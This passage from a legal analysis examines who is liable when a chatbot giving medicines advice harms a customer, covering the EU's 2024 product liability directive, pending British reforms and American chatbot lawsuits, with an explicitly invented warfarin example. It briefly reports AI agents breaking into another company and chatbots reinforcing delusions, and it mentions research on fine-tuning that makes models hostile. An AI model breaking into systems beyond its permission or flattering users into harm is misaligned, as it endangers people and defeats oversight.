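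A partial withdrawal may avoid the dilemma. If 20 of the 30 dangerous answers concern the 100 daily questions about toddlers, the chain can send those questions to pharmacists and leave the chatbot running for everyone else. Cutting the chatbot's traffic to a tenth would be less useful, because the parents who still reached it would face the same risk. Srivastava makes a similar distinction, and for serious harms accepts a restriction only if it blocks the route by which the failure reaches people.

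The chain should test its telephone service before customers have to rely on it. It could close the chatbot for an hour on a quiet morning, count how many customers reach a pharmacist by phone, and ask the others what they did instead.

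## Deciding who is liable when a changed system causes harm

Even if the pharmacy chain monitors its chatbot carefully, some bad advice will reach customers, and one of them may end up in hospital and want compensation. She could sue the chain or the AI company. Both may have changed the chatbot since its first assessment, and each has a reason to blame the other's changes.

### Strict liability and the moment of sale

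In most injury claims, the injured person has to prove fault, usually by showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. European product law also allows claims under strict liability, where the injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Britain's version is in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, sets out its review of this area in *Product liability*, which says the Act was meant to simplify claims where one side knows far more than the other about how a product works.

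Strict liability is attractive for AI because fault is hard to judge. In a negligence case, a court would have to decide what the software producer could have foreseen and which precautions were reasonable, and both are very uncertain (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019).

A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally have a right to expect. Under the EU's 1985 directive, and the British Act based on it, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. This is fair for a dishwasher, because the maker can't stop an owner from rewiring the machine ten years later. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 rules, gives the same reason, that a product normally leaves its manufacturer's control when it goes on the market.

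The maker of a hosted model keeps control of it after launch. Under a literal reading of the old rule, an AI company could launch a safe version, replace it with a dangerous one, and argue that the defect arose after the launch. A court could reject that argument by treating every update as a new supply, but the old rules don't require it to.

### How the 2024 directive deals with updates

The new directive covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, because a directive doesn't by itself let a customer sue a company. In a country that misses the deadline, a customer would generally have to rely on the older national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

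Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

Information is not a product, which could weaken liability claims over chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also just information. An injured customer would reply that she is suing over the software that generated it. Her argument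 seems stronger, because the directive expressly includes AI systems and most chatbots can only do harm through what they write.

The directive makes a manufacturer liable for defects that arise before its control of the product ends, not only for those present at sale. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so the maker of a hosted chatbot may keep it until the service closes. During that time, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect came from a later update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

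The longer period of control also weakens the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Researchers first reported in February 2025 that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile on other subjects. A company that sold a boxed product in 2024 could have argued that researchers hadn't yet discovered this effect. Under the new rules, the relevant knowledge for a chatbot includes what researchers learn while the company still controls the chatbot. Member states can also remove this defence for some products.

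Warnings give companies only limited protection from liability. Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that could go wrong. If the chain advertises a chatbot as a source of medicines advice, telling customers to check every answer with a pharmacist would therefore not be a complete defence.

### When someone else modifies the product

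Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes liable as its manufacturer. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's test of substantial modification applies. The modifier has a defence if it proves that the harm came from a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. For example, a repairer who replaced a dishwasher's pump could use this defence if the door caused the harm. The defence is much less useful to a company that has fine-tuned a language model, because the new weights help to produce every answer.

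Customers' fine-tuning may be within the AI company's control, because the directive defines control to include authorising or consenting to a modification. Merely making it technically possible to connect something to a product isn't consent. But many AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service and run the training on their own computers, so a court could easily find that they had consented. The AI company would then lose the defence that the model was sound when supplied.

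### Proof and time limits

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. An answer that recommends ten times the maximum dose might qualify as an obvious malfunction, but one that leaves out a warning about alcohol probably wouldn't.

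A broader presumption covers technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

An injured person has three years to start proceedings from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but a smaller update doesn't.

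Under that rule, the deadline for a claim could pass before the customer is harmed. Suppose the chain launches its chatbot in January 2027 and revises the prompt every fortnight, always within a plan that its first assessment covered. By January 2037 it will have made 260 revisions, none of them substantial. A customer harmed in February 2037 by the previous week's revision would apparently be too late to claim under the directive. In practice the chain would almost certainly have replaced the model by then, which would probably restart the ten-year period. But the rule still gives companies a reason to describe their changes as minor.

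### What Britain may change

The same customer would have a harder time in Britain, where strict liability law was written for physical goods. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) includes the question of whether to extend the Act's definition of "product" to intangible software. Until Parliament changes the law, someone harmed by a chatbot on a website will probably have to prove negligence.

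Some lawyers think that is good enough. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has examined AI harms under the 1987 Act and the ordinary law on negligence and false statements, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce concluded that existing doctrines should be sufficient because judges can extend them by analogy, as they have for earlier technologies. Judges probably can, but an injured customer would have to pay for the test case and risk losing it.

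On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed reforms similar to the EU's. "Product" would include software, AI systems supplied digitally, and the design features of social media platforms. Courts could presume a defect in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, and a "risk-sharing mechanism" would apply to those cases. The ten-year limit would restart when a producer substantially modified a product. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so any new Act is unlikely before 2028.

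Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the UK government promised in October's budget to consult next year on who should pay when insecure technology leads to a breach. The consultation will build on the Law Commission's work.

A wider definition of "product" would help injured customers, but it might leave the wrong company to pay. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. Suppose the pharmacy chain's contract limits the AI company's liability to one year's fees of £60,000. If a court awards a customer £400,000, the chain could pay at least £340,000 even if the model was the main cause of the harm. The EU directive forbids contract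 terms that limit what the injured person can claim, but it largely leaves claims between the companies to national law.

### The European Parliament's argument over AI liability

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament argued about whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

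Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and wanted the same for AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

The 2024 directive already gives a person injured by an AI system much the same claim as one injured by a charger, so neither comparison is quite right. Kokalari's answer is also incomplete, since the AI Act mostly regulates what companies must do and doesn't set up a scheme for compensating victims. The real gap is that discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses don't by themselves trigger liability under the product directive. People who suffer these harms, such as a job applicant whom recruitment software rejects because of her race, have to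 rely on other laws, often with the burden of proof that the withdrawn proposal would have eased.

Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI. Like other product rules, product liability doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Cases like this are a better argument for a new law than the phone charger example.

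### Is a chatbot a product? The American cases

American courts have to settle whether software is a product, a question the EU has answered in legislation. They have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, and strict product liability generally doesn't apply to services.

The first important chatbot case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or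 expressions within it.

The ruling decided less than some headlines suggested, because at that stage a judge only asks whether the claim could succeed if the alleged facts are true. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question remained open, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. scenarica's *The Warning Label* notes that the settlement also meant no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

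The case also tested how far up the supply chain liability could extend. The judge found that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google replied that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not created, designed or managed the app. The pharmacy's AI company would probably make a similar argument.

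The largest group of cases is now in California, where a court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequately testing its "sycophantic design", as the National Law Review reports. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to another National Law Review article. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail, though negligence claims could continue. The plaintiffs may also have to prove which version each person used, since OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour several times in 2025.

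Other rulings have not addressed the question. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the dispute was about whether the suit could run alongside a similar case in state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In September, OpenAI asked a Florida court to throw out a case about a university shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

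The case closest to the pharmacy's is a Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI. He alleges that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In a medical-advice suit that scenarica calls Winters, OpenAI answered that it never designed ChatGPT to replace a healthcare provider and that its terms warn users not to rely on it as their only source of medical guidance.

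Congress could settle who is liable. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer.

### Product, service or speech

The argument for calling a chatbot a product is that one company designs it, supplies it to millions of people on the same terms, and knows far more about its dangers than they do. If the chatbot injures a few of them, the company can spread the cost over all its customers.

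A chatbot can be called a service because the company runs it continuously and produces each answer for one person, as an accountant or a doctor would. That description is fair, but it is a poor reason for lighter liability, because a company that runs the system every day has more chance to prevent harm than one that sold a product and never saw it again. Calling the chatbot a service doesn't end liability either, since the company can still be sued for negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending product liability to social media, describes a March 2026 case that the plaintiff won without strict liability, when a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features.

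The free speech argument is harder to answer. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the Garcia suit, as it has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The free speech group FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawsuits might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

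In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the book's ideas were not a product, but distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools. It also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do. A chatbot that argues about politics is closer to the encyclopedia, while one that works out a dose of paracetamol for a particular child is closer to the chart.

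### Does instability make the label wrong?

The 2024 directive allows for software that changes and ties liability to whoever controls the changes, which weakens the claim that only a fixed object can be a product. On this view, "product" is mainly a way of deciding who pays, and it works as long as the person or company controlling the changes can be identified.

Critics reply that a defect is a departure from some standard, and that a chatbot's behaviour varies too much for a court to measure it against one. Mindy Duffourc makes a version of this argument in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). She argues that AI products have "behavior", whereas older products had static conditions, and that the law has standards of behaviour for people and companies but not for products. She also points out that one American state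 classed an online gambling app as a product and another did not. She proposes keeping the product label but adding a new category of "risk management defects".

The name suggests that courts would ask how well the company had managed its product's risks. If so, they might return to much of the inquiry into reasonable care that strict liability was meant to avoid. But they would at least have something to assess, such as whether the chain ran a regression test before each release.

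When an update causes harm, the missing baseline is less of a problem because a court can compare the new version with the old one. The comparison isn't conclusive, since under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, whether older or newer. But if the old chatbot always warned customers about a drug combination and the new one often doesn't, it is hard to argue that the public had no right to expect the warning.

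A stable chatbot would raise the harder question of whether one bad answer is enough to make it defective. Suppose the chatbot meets its limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, which is ten a day. If 1 in 100 of those leads to an injury, about 36 people a year get hurt. A dishwasher that catches fire is defective even if 99,999 others are fine, and by that standard the chain would owe compensation to all 36. But a medicine with a known, rare and acceptable side effect isn't defective just because one patient suffers it. If courts judged the chatbot's overall failure rate in the same way, they might award nothing to anyone, and freezing the model wouldn't help them choose between the two standards.

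The first approach seems better for clear errors such as a double dose. The chain gains from the 9,990 answers a day that aren't dangerous and can insure against the ones that are, while the customer can do neither. Companies will dislike this approach because meeting a safety standard wouldn't protect them from paying compensation.

The other criticism is that the maker and the modifier will blame each other, and they certainly will. The directive addresses this with joint liability. If both are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies can argue about their shares afterwards. This protects her as long as at least one of them can pay, but she still has to establish that each company she sues is liable.

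### One harm, two changes

Suppose the chain launches its chatbot in Ireland in January 2027. In March the AI company replaces the rented model. In April the chain fine-tunes the new model on its 20,000 old conversations, using the AI company's service. In May a customer tells the chatbot that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. It tells her that's fine. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and she spends a week in hospital.

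Experts then sent her exact message to four versions of the chatbot, 500 times each, with the same prompt and leaflets. The results, also invented, show how often each version gave the dangerous answer.

| | Before the chain's fine-tuning | After the chain's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 in 500 (0.2%) | 5 in 500 (1%) |
| New model | 4 in 500 (0.8%) | 60 in 500 (12%) |

The chain can truthfully say that its fine-tuning did little harm to the old model, and the AI company can truthfully say that the new model was nearly always safe until the chain changed it. Without the update, the risk of a dangerous answer would have been 1% instead of 12%, so there is roughly a 92% chance that the customer would have had a safe answer. By the same reasoning, there is a 93% chance that she would have had one without the fine-tuning. The figures add up to more than 100% because the dangerous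 answer usually needed both changes.

| Law | Pharmacy chain | AI company | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Liable if the chatbot was defective, because it offers the chatbot under its own name | Liable if the model was itself defective and made the chatbot defective | The conversation, the comparison of versions, and who controlled the fine-tuning |
| Present British law | Probably liable only if it was careless | Uncertain, because the customer must show that it owed her a duty of care | What each company tested and knew before release |
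| Law Commission's proposals | Probably similar to the EU | Probably similar to the EU, but the details aren't final | Similar to the EU, with a presumption in exceptionally difficult cases |
| American state law | Strictly liable in some states if the chatbot is a product and was defective; otherwise negligence | The same, and it may argue that the model was sound when supplied | Whether the fault lies in the design, and whether a safer design was available |

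In Ireland the customer would do best to sue the chain first. It counts as a manufacturer whether or not its fine-tuning was a substantial modification, so she wouldn't have to argue that point. The AI company would say that the defect came from the chain's design, which is a defence for component makers. She could answer that a model sold for fine-tuning should keep its most important warnings after it, and that the company ran the training itself.

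In Britain, the comparison of versions would still help show what caused the bad answer, but it wouldn't prove carelessness. The chain might win if it had run a full regression test and found nothing, but it would be in a much weaker position if it had skipped the test to save 800 hours of marking.

Much of this depends on being able to run the old model again. If the AI company has retired it, the experts can fill in only the bottom row of the first table, which shows the risk rising from 0.8% to 12% after the chain's fine-tuning. With the evidence about the update lost, the chain looks entirely responsible. Its configuration records can prove which version was in use, but they don't let the experts run that version.

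The directive only partly solves this. If the customer has sued the AI company, she can ask the court to make it disclose evidence it has, including new documents compiled from existing material. It is unclear whether she could make the company restart an archived model and ask it 500 questions. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies outside the case, so if she sues only the chain, the chain may have to rely on national law or its contract to get access to the old model.
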